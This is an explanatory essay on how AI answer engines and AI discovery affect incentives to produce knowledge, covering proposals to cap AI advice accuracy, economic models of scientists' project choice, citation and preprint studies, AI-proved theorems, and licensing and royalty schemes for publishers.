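If accurate advice reduces welfare in the long run, a regulator could in principle make it less accurate. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar propose adding random noise to AI advice in two phases. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people study and the stock recovers. It then caps the advice's accuracy at the level that maximises long-run welfare, about 1.5 in the worked example. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes both phases as generally necessary, but in the working paper the first is unnecessary if the stock is already large enough.

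Noise in the stock market is unintentional, but here the regulator would have to give people worse advice on purpose. Robbins compares the policy to "garbling the food supply to force children to forage". With the cap in the worked example, people are wrong about their own situation 11% of the time instead of 3%. In medicine, the policy could mean withholding a correct diagnosis from a patient today so that future patients benefit from better general knowledge.

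Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's welfare measure also makes the policy look better than it should. They average welfare over an infinite future, so temporary gains don't affect the result. If a regulator capped τ at 1.5 from the start instead of allowing 4, the first five generations in the example would be worse off. Whether later generations' gains justify that loss depends on how much weight those generations get and whether the model is reliable that far ahead.

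A cap would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi note that no company wants to make its product worse, and that a country acting alone would put its companies at a disadvantage. They think limits might be more practical within particular professions, some of which already regulate how their members give advice.

The experiments suggest a gentler option, changing how AI helps without making it less accurate. The version of GPT-4 that withheld direct answers prevented nearly all the harm in Turkey without telling students anything false. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that after feedback encouraging them to think about their own learning, people asked an AI for fewer solutions and later did better without it. Rewarding them for effort had no significant effect. Such methods suit schools, where students are supposed to learn and teachers can choose the software. But the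 saver only wants to know where to put her money, so she would probably switch to an AI that tells her.

Sharing more of what people learn would help without making anyone's advice worse. MIT Stone Center recommends public forums, professional networks and open repositories, and Kallel and El Louadi also prefer this approach to a cap. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets reward predictions about individuals much more than checking and replicating results, and calls for public institutions that reward verification. If such measures doubled the effective size of the community in the worked example, long-run welfare at τ = 4 would rise from 0.65 to 0.74, close to the 0.76 possible under the best cap.

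## Scientific research: citations, effort and machine discovery

Scientists publish on purpose, unlike the saver in the learning model, who adds to public knowledge by accident. Their reward is recognition, which can bring citations, a university post and the next grant. AI answers don't reduce that reward as long as scientists still get the credit, so the paradox is least likely to arise in science.

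AI can still change which questions a researcher studies, who gets the credit and how many papers she writes. In mathematics, it can also reach the answer before she does.

### How far to go beyond what is known

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models how a scientist chooses her next project when the people who use her findings have AI. He builds on work by Carnehl and Schneider, whose model has no AI.

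Questions in the model lie along a line, like doses of a drug. Suppose trials have measured the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg. Similar doses probably have similar effects, so a doctor can guess the effect of 12 mg with some confidence, but she knows much less about 30 mg. The variance of her guess at a distance d from one end of a gap of length X is

d × (X − d) / X

Beyond the highest tested dose there is a result on only one side, and the variance is simply d.

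An exact answer is worth 1 to the doctor, and a guess is worth 1 − variance/q. She acts on a guess only if its variance is below q, since otherwise she does better by doing nothing. The scientist's reward is proportional to the total improvement that her finding brings to such decisions. If she tests a dose d beyond the highest one so far, the improvement is

d − d²/(6q)

The first term counts the doses that now lie between two results. The second subtracts what doctors lose because they still have to guess at those doses. With q = 10, a test 20 mg beyond the highest dose is worth 13.3, a test 30 mg beyond it is worth 15, and a test 40 mg beyond it is worth 13.3 again because such a wide gap leaves too much guesswork. If research costs almost nothing, the scientist tests 30 mg beyond the highest dose.

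Now suppose doctors get an AI that answers perfectly for any dose between two tested ones, provided the two are close enough together. The widest gap it can handle is its range (X_A in the paper). Within that range doctors no longer have to guess, so a step of 20 mg is worth the full 20. An AI with a range of 10 mg doesn't affect the scientist's choice, because 10 is less than the 15 she can get without it. She shortens her step from 30 mg to 20 if the range is 20 mg, and lengthens it to 40 if the range is 40 mg.

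She could instead fill a gap. Guesses already make the 40 mg gap between 10 and 50 mg worth 13.3. A test at 30 mg raises that to 26.7 without AI, and to 40 with an AI that can bridge each half. AI therefore doubles the gain from this test, from 13.3 to 26.7. Gans counts the full 40 as the gain, which overlooks what doctors could already guess. With that corrected, and with research costs close to zero, the model gives these results:

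| Widest gap the AI can bridge | Next test beyond the highest dose | Value of that test | Gaps she fills before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 30 mg | 15 | over 43 mg |
| 10 mg | 30 mg | 15 | over 43 mg |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 | over 35 mg |
| 30 mg | 30 mg | 30 | over 43 mg |
| 40 mg | 40 mg | 40 | over 52 mg |

Moderately capable AI makes scientists more cautious. They choose questions closer to what is already known, and they fill smaller gaps. Very capable AI leads them to choose more distant questions and makes them less interested in gaps, many of which the AI can already fill.

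Gans's assumptions imply that the cautious middle range persists even when research is expensive, although he suggests it might vanish. An AI whose range equals the step the scientist would have chosen anyway makes that step more valuable. If the AI's range is slightly shorter, it must therefore be worth shortening the step slightly to stay within it. The cautious range runs from 15 to 30 mg when research costs almost nothing, and from about 9 to 20 mg when it costs a great deal.

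The scientist also works harder when she has an AI worth using, because it makes success more valuable. In the model, a higher chance of success takes more effort. At one intermediate setting for how much effort this takes (η = 1 in the paper), she aims for a 36% chance of finding the answer if she has no AI and 48% if she has one worth using. In private study, by contrast, better advice leads people to make less effort.

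Gans regards the shorter steps as efficient, since doctors get perfect answers in return. But even without AI, scientists take shorter steps than is best for society, because they ignore how a distant finding opens up later research. In part of the middle range, AI shortens their steps even though long ones would still be better for society.

### What the model assumes about credit

More accurate AI raises the scientist's reward here because Gans credits her with every decision her finding improves, including those doctors make by asking the AI. A newspaper gets nothing from readers who ask the AI instead. If the scientist received only half the credit for what the AI does with her results, the AI's range would have to reach 30 mg instead of 15 before it affected her choice of project.

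The AI in the model also never makes a mistake within its range. If an AI already gave the right answer about 30 mg, nobody would test that dose, and nothing would be lost. But nobody would test it if the AI were confidently wrong either, so the error would remain.

Gans points to structural biology as evidence for the model. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is accurate for many proteins, and experimenters have turned to structures it predicts poorly, such as large complexes and flexible regions. This fits the model's prediction that scientists abandon gaps an AI can bridge. It doesn't show that they place new experiments exactly where the AI can use them, which is the model's more unusual prediction.

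### Papers that use AI attract more citations

The largest study of AI and scientific careers is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026). They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers, published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, for ones that applied AI. They found 310,957, or 0.75%.

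Those papers received 98.7% more citations a year than the others. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

These gaps are too large to attribute to AI alone. Well-funded laboratories may adopt new methods first, and someone who writes thirty papers has more chances to use AI in one of them than someone who writes three. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

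Most of the AI in these papers was also very different from an answer engine. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which scientists use to classify data such as medical scans. The results therefore show that scientists who use AI as a research tool get plenty of recognition, but little about how much recognition scientists get when people learn of their findings through a chatbot.

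### Whether science is getting narrower

Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of subjects. They turned the title and abstract of each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each to its most remote paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for papers using AI. The pattern held in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

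They describe this as a contraction of science, which claims more than they measured. A batch of AI papers is narrower than a batch of other papers, but AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. Adding them to the literature doesn't narrow it unless their authors would otherwise have studied something more unusual. That may well happen, because AI was most common in areas with abundant data, and a young researcher who sees what brings citations has a reason to move into those areas.

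Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same conventional paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. Citations were also more concentrated among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. The coefficient is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of them.

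### Whether language models favour famous work

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether AI tools steer readers towards famous papers and found the opposite. A concentration of citations among AI papers therefore doesn't mean that the tools are steering readers this way. Such steering would matter for the recognition reward, because a newcomer whose work never appears in an AI's summary gains little from publishing it.

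Their first test used 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, while Google's search had nothing similar. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing then opened books 26.3% more often. They also opened papers that were about 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations.

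The second test covered what researchers cited after they began writing with language models. Compared with researchers who didn't use the models, they cited works that were 0.38 years younger on average and had 2.3% fewer citations. They were also 11.9% more likely to cite books.

These effects are small, and the people who switched to Bing for its chatbot may already have had broader tastes. The data also end in June 2024, before AI systems could search the literature at length and write a report on it. Still, the data don't support the fear that language models push everyone towards the same classics.

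*Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* describes a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. They are probably a small share of all the references in those papers, but each one credits nobody where a real author might have received credit.

### Forty thousand papers a month

Growth in the number of research papers has sped up, although the number might be expected to fall if AI were discouraging research. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

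Volunteers check these submissions, and the volume of papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets in September. On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap and explains that before AI, the time needed to write a paper kept submissions down. The limit affects only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers a month, so the total can keep growing. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

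Language models account for part of the growth. Kusumegi and colleagues identified authors whose abstracts started showing signs of AI writing, and compared their later output with similar authors' output. After adopting a language model, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences. The comparison probably overstates the effect somewhat, because authors count as adopters from the date of their first paper with these signs, and people who are about to publish a lot are more likely to post such a paper.

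The gains were larger for authors less likely to be native English speakers. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia. Across the three sites, it rose by 23.7% to 46.2% among researchers with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests much of the benefit came from faster writing.

### Why more papers need not mean more research

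Faster writing can let a researcher publish more papers without reducing the research behind each one. Suppose a biologist spends 600 hours in the laboratory on each paper and 200 hours writing it up. If AI cuts the writing to 20 hours, each paper takes 620 hours instead of 800, and she can publish 29% more in the same working time. In this case the public gains, because the time she saves on writing goes into experiments.

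But she could also spend the saved time splitting one experiment into two papers, which would double her publications without adding to knowledge. A count of papers can't distinguish these two cases or measure effort. To measure effort, researchers would have to count hours worked, experiments run or samples collected.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Good writing is no longer a rough sign that an author has taken care. That makes weak papers harder to spot, but it doesn't show that the average paper got worse.

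Every extra paper also takes other people's time. Requarth's *AI won’t fix a broken system* quotes a comparison with "adding lanes to a highway" when a tollbooth is causing the delay. In science, the tollbooth includes the people who check and use the results. If the number of papers doubles while reviewers, university posts and grants stay the same, each paper gets half as much scrutiny and does half as much to win its author a post or grant. Scientists may then have to write more just to maintain their standing, and recognition loses value even though AI has not revealed anything they wanted to keep to themselves.

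Avasthi (2026), a researcher, objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers have available. She argues that people who use AI and automated laboratories can get from one question to the next in days, and that the research is still theirs because they choose the questions and judge the results. She is right that a limit on numbers holds back good papers along with bad ones, but posting without a limit leaves readers to sort them.

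In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 survey of more than 1,800 scientists, 98% thought AI would speed up discovery in their field, and 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The respondents had chosen to use ChatGPT, so probably few of them were sceptics.

### Theorems that no person had proved

Most of the models so far assume that people discover things and AI passes them on. Gans makes this assumption explicit by modelling an AI that can fill the space between known points but can't go beyond them. The assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI can now make discoveries itself.

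On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Three weeks later, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

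In the same release, OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. According to the hypothesis, the time a program needs to find a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions grows exponentially, in the worst case, as the problem gets larger.

These theorems are original knowledge, even though the AI systems learned from earlier human mathematics, as every mathematician does. If better AI discouraged people from doing mathematics altogether, the stock of theorems could still grow, because AI systems can produce new ones. This rules out, for mathematics, the kind of collapse in which nothing replaces the knowledge people stop producing.

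### Results that are harder to check

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because Lean can check a proof quickly and with certainty, so an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds. A system trying to invent a better method for training other AI systems would need to run an expensive experiment for each attempt, and a small improvement might be luck.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the October results could be a step towards general intelligence or merely a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can verify answers. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure for outsiders to tell which. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI can make discoveries by experiment.

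### Fields that need new observations

Experiments on AI training take place inside a computer, but most science requires somebody to observe something outside one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents compared the effects of disrupting different genes with what the scientific literature reported, and proposed biological mechanisms that might explain those effects.

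People had done the experiments that produced the data, and they will have to do more to find out which of the proposed mechanisms are real. AI made the work in between much faster. Good ideas now take less effort to produce, so each new measurement can feed many analyses and may become more valuable. But making measurements may also become relatively unrewarding. If an outside team can analyse a shared data set in half an hour, the laboratory that spent three years collecting it has less time to publish its own discoveries from it. The laboratory may prefer to keep the data private, as the programmer can keep her fix private.

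That depends on what earns credit. A laboratory that received full recognition for its data would be glad to see others use it. But if most of the recognition goes to whoever publishes the explanation, faster analysis weakens the reward for observation. This comes close to the original paradox, in which the analyst who counts cars gains less from her work when other people can read her findings in the price.

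Hao and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the crowding of AI research into areas with plenty of data, calling for AI that can gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing ones. Robots can already run some laboratory experiments, so observation need not always require a person, but someone must still be willing to pay for the equipment and materials.

### Who pays for machine discovery

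OpenAI paid for the computing behind its October results. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems. These figures leave out the cost of building the model, but they are small compared with the cost of the years a mathematician might spend on one of the problems.

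OpenAI doesn't charge anyone for using the theorems, so it has not solved Arrow's problem of how to sell information. Like a scientist, it earns a reputation instead, because solving a famous problem shows customers, investors and future employees how good its models are. This reward will last only as long as theorems impress people, and a company may see little benefit in solving its ten-thousandth problem.

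Part of the effort falls on other people, such as those who check the results for mistakes. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) summarises a report by The Verge in which more than three dozen mathematicians described the October release in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". OpenAI had published over 700 manuscripts at once, most of them without a Lean proof. Within two days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others.

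Even a proof that Lean has checked may teach people little at first. OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups of mathematicians to understand them. Explaining a machine's proof could become a respected kind of work, but at present the greatest recognition goes to the first person to prove a theorem.

### What companies choose to publish

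The October release made the theorems public but revealed much less about how the AI had found them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Other mathematicians can use the theorems, but they can't easily learn how to get more without access to OpenAI's model.

OpenAI plans to give up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. This would lower their research costs, though OpenAI could later withdraw the access. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on what researchers share through the programme.

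Companies can gain publicity by publishing theorems, which are rarely worth much as secrets. A promising drug or a better way to train AI would be worth a great deal to its owner. If machines learn to discover such things, the companies that own the machines will earn more by using the discoveries privately or patenting them than by giving them away. The world could then produce more original knowledge while the stock of shared knowledge grew more slowly. University scientists are much more likely to publish, because their careers depend on it.

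### Starting on a problem that a machine may solve first

A mathematician choosing a problem today has to consider whether it will still be open when she finishes. Suppose it needs three years of work and she has a 50% chance of solving it. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received. If a company made a similar attempt every six months at the same success rate, her problem would have a 56% chance of staying open for three years. Her chance of solving it first would fall from 50% to about 28%.

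The real risk could be lower, because the problems that survive each attempt are harder, or higher, because the models keep improving. It also varies by subject, and is much higher for a student of algebra than for one whose research is counting nesting birds.

Mathematicians have objected to how companies enter this race. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reported complaints in August 2026 about how OpenAI had released ten earlier results. In September, an advisory group of nine researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton published guidelines for AI companies. According to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, the first request was that companies stop testing difficult mathematical problems on private models. OpenAI consulted the group before its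 October release but acknowledged that it still uses unsolved problems to evaluate its models.

A mathematician who fears that a machine will prove her theorem first may give up because there may be nothing left for her to find. Grossman and Stiglitz's analyst stops for a different reason, which is that others can use her finding for free. If a machine does prove the theorem, the public still gets it. The public loses if the mathematician gives up and no machine solves the problem, or if her three years of work would have trained her, and taught her students, to ask questions that no company had thought of.

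No study has yet measured whether people are avoiding such problems. The October release is only two months old, and doctoral students usually keep a subject for years. Any avoidance should appear first in new students' choices, particularly as a move away from clearly stated questions with checkable answers, which suit AI best. Some students may instead take up problems they would have found too daunting without AI.

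## Paying for sources: licences, royalties and public funding

A university pays a mathematician whether or not anyone visits its website to read her theorem. A local newspaper depends on the income its readers bring in, so when it loses too many of them to an answer engine, it stops sending a reporter to cover the council. If the engine's owner paid the newspaper roughly what those readers used to bring in, the newspaper would have the same reason to cover the council as before.

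### Who has a reason to pay

In the earlier example, an engine took 600 of the newspaper's 1,000 tenant readers. Each reader was worth 1 to the newspaper, so the remaining 400 left it 100 short of the 500 it needed to cover a meeting. A payment of 600 would fully restore the newspaper's old incentive, though 100 would be enough for this meeting. Suppose the engine's owner earns 0.5 from each answer, or 300 in total. An owner with no competitors would be willing to pay the 100, because the engine couldn't answer the tenants' questions without the report.

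Suppose five AI companies share the 600 tenants equally. Each earns 60 from the report, so none would pay 100 alone, even though together they earn 300. With two companies, each would earn 150 and could afford the payment, but each would rather the other made it, because both can use the report once it is published.

If the newspaper sold its story to only one company, the others could still take the facts from any site that repeats them, because copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it. If an exclusive deal did work, the other companies' users would be left without the answer, which is the drawback Arrow saw in any charge for existing knowledge.

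### When pages fail to replace themselves

*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) models an AI platform that undervalues the content its sources will produce in future. The platform keeps users on its own pages and sends too few visitors to publishers. Information that is costly to produce can then become "subcritical", a term from nuclear physics for a chain reaction too weak to sustain itself.

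Suppose that visits to 100 useful pages pay for 110 new ones by the time the old ones go stale. If the platform keeps a fifth of those visits, the rest pay for only 88. If each later generation shrinks by the same proportion, only 53 pages are left after five generations. In Chan's model, this decline can happen even if every page is truthful, every answer is accurate and every user is sensible to take the quicker option.

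Visits also provide evidence about which sources people find useful. When visits disappear, conventional search has less of this evidence and gets worse, so more people turn to AI, which reduces visits further. Money alone would not fix this, and two of Chan's four remedies seem designed to replace the lost evidence.

The first remedy is a visitor-replacement royalty, which pays publishers for the visits that AI displaces. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews removed about 0.25 visits per search, so if a visit were worth 2 cents to a publisher, Google would owe half a cent for each search with an Overview. Google could keep the estimate up to date by hiding Overviews from a small random group of users. The calculation would become harder as people stopped using search engines, since nobody can observe how many sites a lifelong chatbot user would otherwise have visited.

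The second remedy, audited provenance, would establish where the information in an answer came from. Without it, the royalty could go to the wrong people. Suppose the engine's owner paid the full 600 for the council story but split it equally among all the sites that carried it. If more than five other sites had copied the story, the newspaper would get less than the 100 it needs.

Chan also proposes human-information audits, in which people would presumably check the quality of sources directly. Another proposal is compensation for "keystone" topics, on which much other knowledge depends. A royalty based on visits would pay almost nothing for a record of river levels that ten people consult, even if the local flood warnings rely on it. But somebody would have to decide which topics count as keystones, and publishers would lobby for their own topics.

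### What AI companies pay in 2026

AI companies pay for some news, despite the temptation to free-ride. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta agreed in 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. That is a large sum for a newsroom, but only about half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue, based on the $2.28 billion it took in during its latest quarter. Meta also has deals with CNN, Fox News, USA Today, Condé Nast and the magazine publisher People Inc.

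People Inc. reported $52.7 million in quarterly "licensing and other" revenue, with significant contributions from Meta and Apple News. A company executive called the Meta contract an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". A flat fee helps keep a publisher in business, but at least until the contract comes up for renewal, the fee is the same whether the publisher produces one investigation or ten. It therefore does little to restore the incentive to report any particular story.

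Anthropic started paying news publishers later than its main competitors did. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) cites an Adweek report that Anthropic signed a deal with the Associated Press just before the November midterms, for an undisclosed sum. The deal covered polling data on election night. No news publisher had sued Anthropic, so it was probably paying for fast, reliable data that would have been hard to get elsewhere in time. Companies have much less reason to pay for a story that will be widely repeated by the next morning.

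A growing share of deals concerns this kind of current information. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a list of deals kept by Rob Kelly, who finds that training is becoming less common in them. This is good for reporters, because a company has little reason to pay again for an old article it has trained on, but needs new articles every day.

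Some schemes pay publishers according to use. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), Perplexity pays publishers when its answers draw on their licensed content, and ProRata gives half the revenue from advertisements beside its answers to the publishers whose work contributed. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which represents publishers of all sizes. Yahoo pays a single fee for the whole collection, and the fee rises with revenue so that new AI companies can afford to join (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

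The collective divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026) notes in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that a page used only to check a fact may earn less. This could pay original reporting less than longer articles about the same events. If one newspaper has the document that proves the mayor took a bribe, and another site has a long article about the scandal, the AI product may take one fact from the first and six paragraphs from the second.

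Publishers can also charge for crawling. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a marketplace where sites can set a price per crawl. According to Digital Content Next, OpenAI's crawlers took about 1,700 pages for each visitor they sent back, and Anthropic's took about 73,000. At a tenth of a cent per page, OpenAI would pay $1.70 for every visitor it sent. But an AI can use a page crawled once to answer thousands of questions, so the publisher, like Arrow's seller, is effectively paid only for the first use.

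### Forums and Wikipedia

Reddit earns modest revenue by licensing its users' conversations to Google and OpenAI. Its "other revenue", which includes these licences, rose from $39 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $48 million in the third (The Next Web, *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%*; Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Advertising brought in $847 million in the third quarter, so a 6% fall in advertising revenue would exceed all of Reddit's other revenue for that quarter.

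Reddit warned in October that if search engines keep sending fewer visitors, its daily users could fall by more than a tenth in the fourth quarter. Most of its advertising revenue comes from people who log in, so revenue would probably fall by less. The licence money goes to the company, not the people who write the posts, who mostly want to be useful or to be read. It can keep the site running, but it gives them no new reason to write.

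Stack Overflow has less to sell. Its users publish their posts under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them on certain conditions, including giving credit. PPC Land points out that this gives the company far less bargaining power than Reddit. Stack Overflow also has little new material to offer, because hardly anyone posts questions there now. Even if revenue from the archive kept the company profitable, that would not mean programmers had started sharing their discoveries again.

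Wikipedia's articles are free to copy, so the Wikimedia Foundation charges for a service instead. Through Wikimedia Enterprise, large companies pay for fast, reliable access to the articles. This keeps knowledge free for readers while recovering some of the cost from its heaviest users. The money supports the foundation's servers and staff, but it can't replace readers who would have noticed a mistake and become editors.

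### Who is left out

Local newspapers, specialist outlets and publishers in languages other than English get almost nothing from AI licensing. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes them as "effectively absent" from the market. The largest deals go to well-known publishers that could afford to sue. An organiser of the collective that Yahoo joined told WAN-IFRA (2026) that compensation for the vast majority of publishers was "effectively zero". The organiser has a service to sell, but Scott Purcell, an independent publisher, agrees that large deals are unusual. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Purcell says that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

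AI companies pay for what is useful to their products, which may not be what the public most needs. A consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. Meta can use a review of running shoes to help sell products, but probably not a report on a council's drainage budget.

Publishers with licences have also lost visitors. According to TollBit, a company that helps sites charge AI crawlers, the click-through rate from AI systems to publishers with deals fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025. For publishers without deals, it fell from 0.8% to 0.27%. Brookings concludes that the advantage of having a deal has "essentially evaporated". This overstates the change, because publishers with deals still had almost five times the click-through rate of the others. However, a rate of 1.3% brings in too few visitors to pay for many reporters.

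### Copyright and competition rules

The price a publisher can charge an AI company depends on what the company could do without permission. In the United States, that depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying of protected work without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a court held that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that its use of books downloaded from pirate sites was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another court accepted Meta's use of pirated books but stressed that better evidence from the authors could have changed the result.

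Under the *Bartz* ruling, an AI company might owe an author no more than the price of one copy of her book. Anthropic nevertheless settled with authors and publishers in September 2025 for about $1.5 billion, which Ehsan puts at roughly $3,000 per work. A settlement for past copying encourages people to write new books only if they expect similar payments in future.

The law on news is less settled. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times was still suing OpenAI in September 2026, while the Brazilian newspaper Folha had ended its suit in June with a commercial deal. Even a complete victory for the Times would protect its wording much better than its facts. An engine could still tell readers what a Times reporter had discovered, as long as it used its own words.

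Competition rules matter because publishers have found it hard to refuse Google. Deegan (2025), who heads an association of Canadian news publishers, asked for a right to leave AI Overviews without disappearing from search. The British order of June 2026 requires Google to offer that choice and gives it nine months to comply, which runs into 2027.

Other proposals go further but are not yet law. According to Brookings, a committee of Britain's House of Lords recommended that the government rule out any copyright exception for AI training. A study for the European Parliament recommended statutory licensing, under which AI companies could use any work but would have to pay a rate set by a regulator. This would stop AI companies from leaving the payment to their competitors, but the regulator would have to guess the right price.

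### Why stronger rights may not be enough

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a powerful AI company would pay creators too little even if it needed their permission to use their work and negotiating cost nothing. Suppose an hour of a creator's work is worth 100 to the company, and the hours creators work are proportional to their hourly pay. If the company pays 100 an hour, it makes no profit. It makes the most profit by paying 50, even though creators then work half as many hours.

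In Dai and colleagues' model, the most original creators lose the most, which they call an "originality penalty". A company training a general AI model prefers representative material, because it helps the model predict what many other people would produce. Unusual work helps less, so the company's offer falls further below the work's value to society. This result is about training and may not apply to current news, where a fact may be worth more to an answer engine if only one newspaper has it.

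Compulsory payment can also lead more customers to buy AI pictures instead of creators' work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' pictures and AI pictures trained on them, and sets the prices of both. If the platform doesn't pay for training, it has to keep creators' pictures cheap enough to sell, or the weaker creator will leave and take her training data with her. If it must share its AI revenue with creators, she will stay even if nobody buys her pictures, so the platform no longer has to keep them cheap.

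With invented values for the model's parameters, the two cases look like this:

| | No payment for training | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an AI picture | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 11% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 51% | 5% |
| Customers who buy AI pictures | 38% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's profit | 0 | 0.15 |
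| Stronger creator's profit | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Customers' gain | 0.14 | less than 0.01 |

(The pictures have qualities of 0.4 and 0.8, the AI has a quality of 0.1 before training, creators get half of the revenue, and staying on the platform costs them 4% of their quality.)

Creators are better off and customers are worse off, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before. This mostly helps the supply of original work, because both creators have a stronger reason to stay. But the model covers only whether they stay, not how much new work they produce. The result also applies only to platforms that sell both kinds of product. A search engine, for example, can't raise the price of a newspaper subscription.

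### Other ways to support original work

Payment by AI companies isn't the only way to restore a reward:

| Arrangement | Reward it restores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | Audience revenue, for large publishers | Pays nothing extra for new findings |
| Payment per use | Audience revenue | Favours popular topics and long text |
| Naming the source in the answer | Recognition | Earns a newspaper little money |
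| Paywall or secrecy | Audience revenue or own use | Shuts out people who could have used the knowledge |
| Collective bargaining | Audience revenue, including for small publishers | Gives sellers the power to overcharge |
| Public funding | Any of the three | Makes officials or committees choose what to fund |
| Production by AI companies | Own use, by the company | Leaves the findings in private hands |

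Naming sources is probably the cheapest of these options. In an audit of AI answers about Canadian news by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the share of answers that named a Canadian source in the text ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When users asked for sources, the share ranged from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude. AI companies could therefore give much more credit than they do, which would help scientists and forum contributors more than newspapers.

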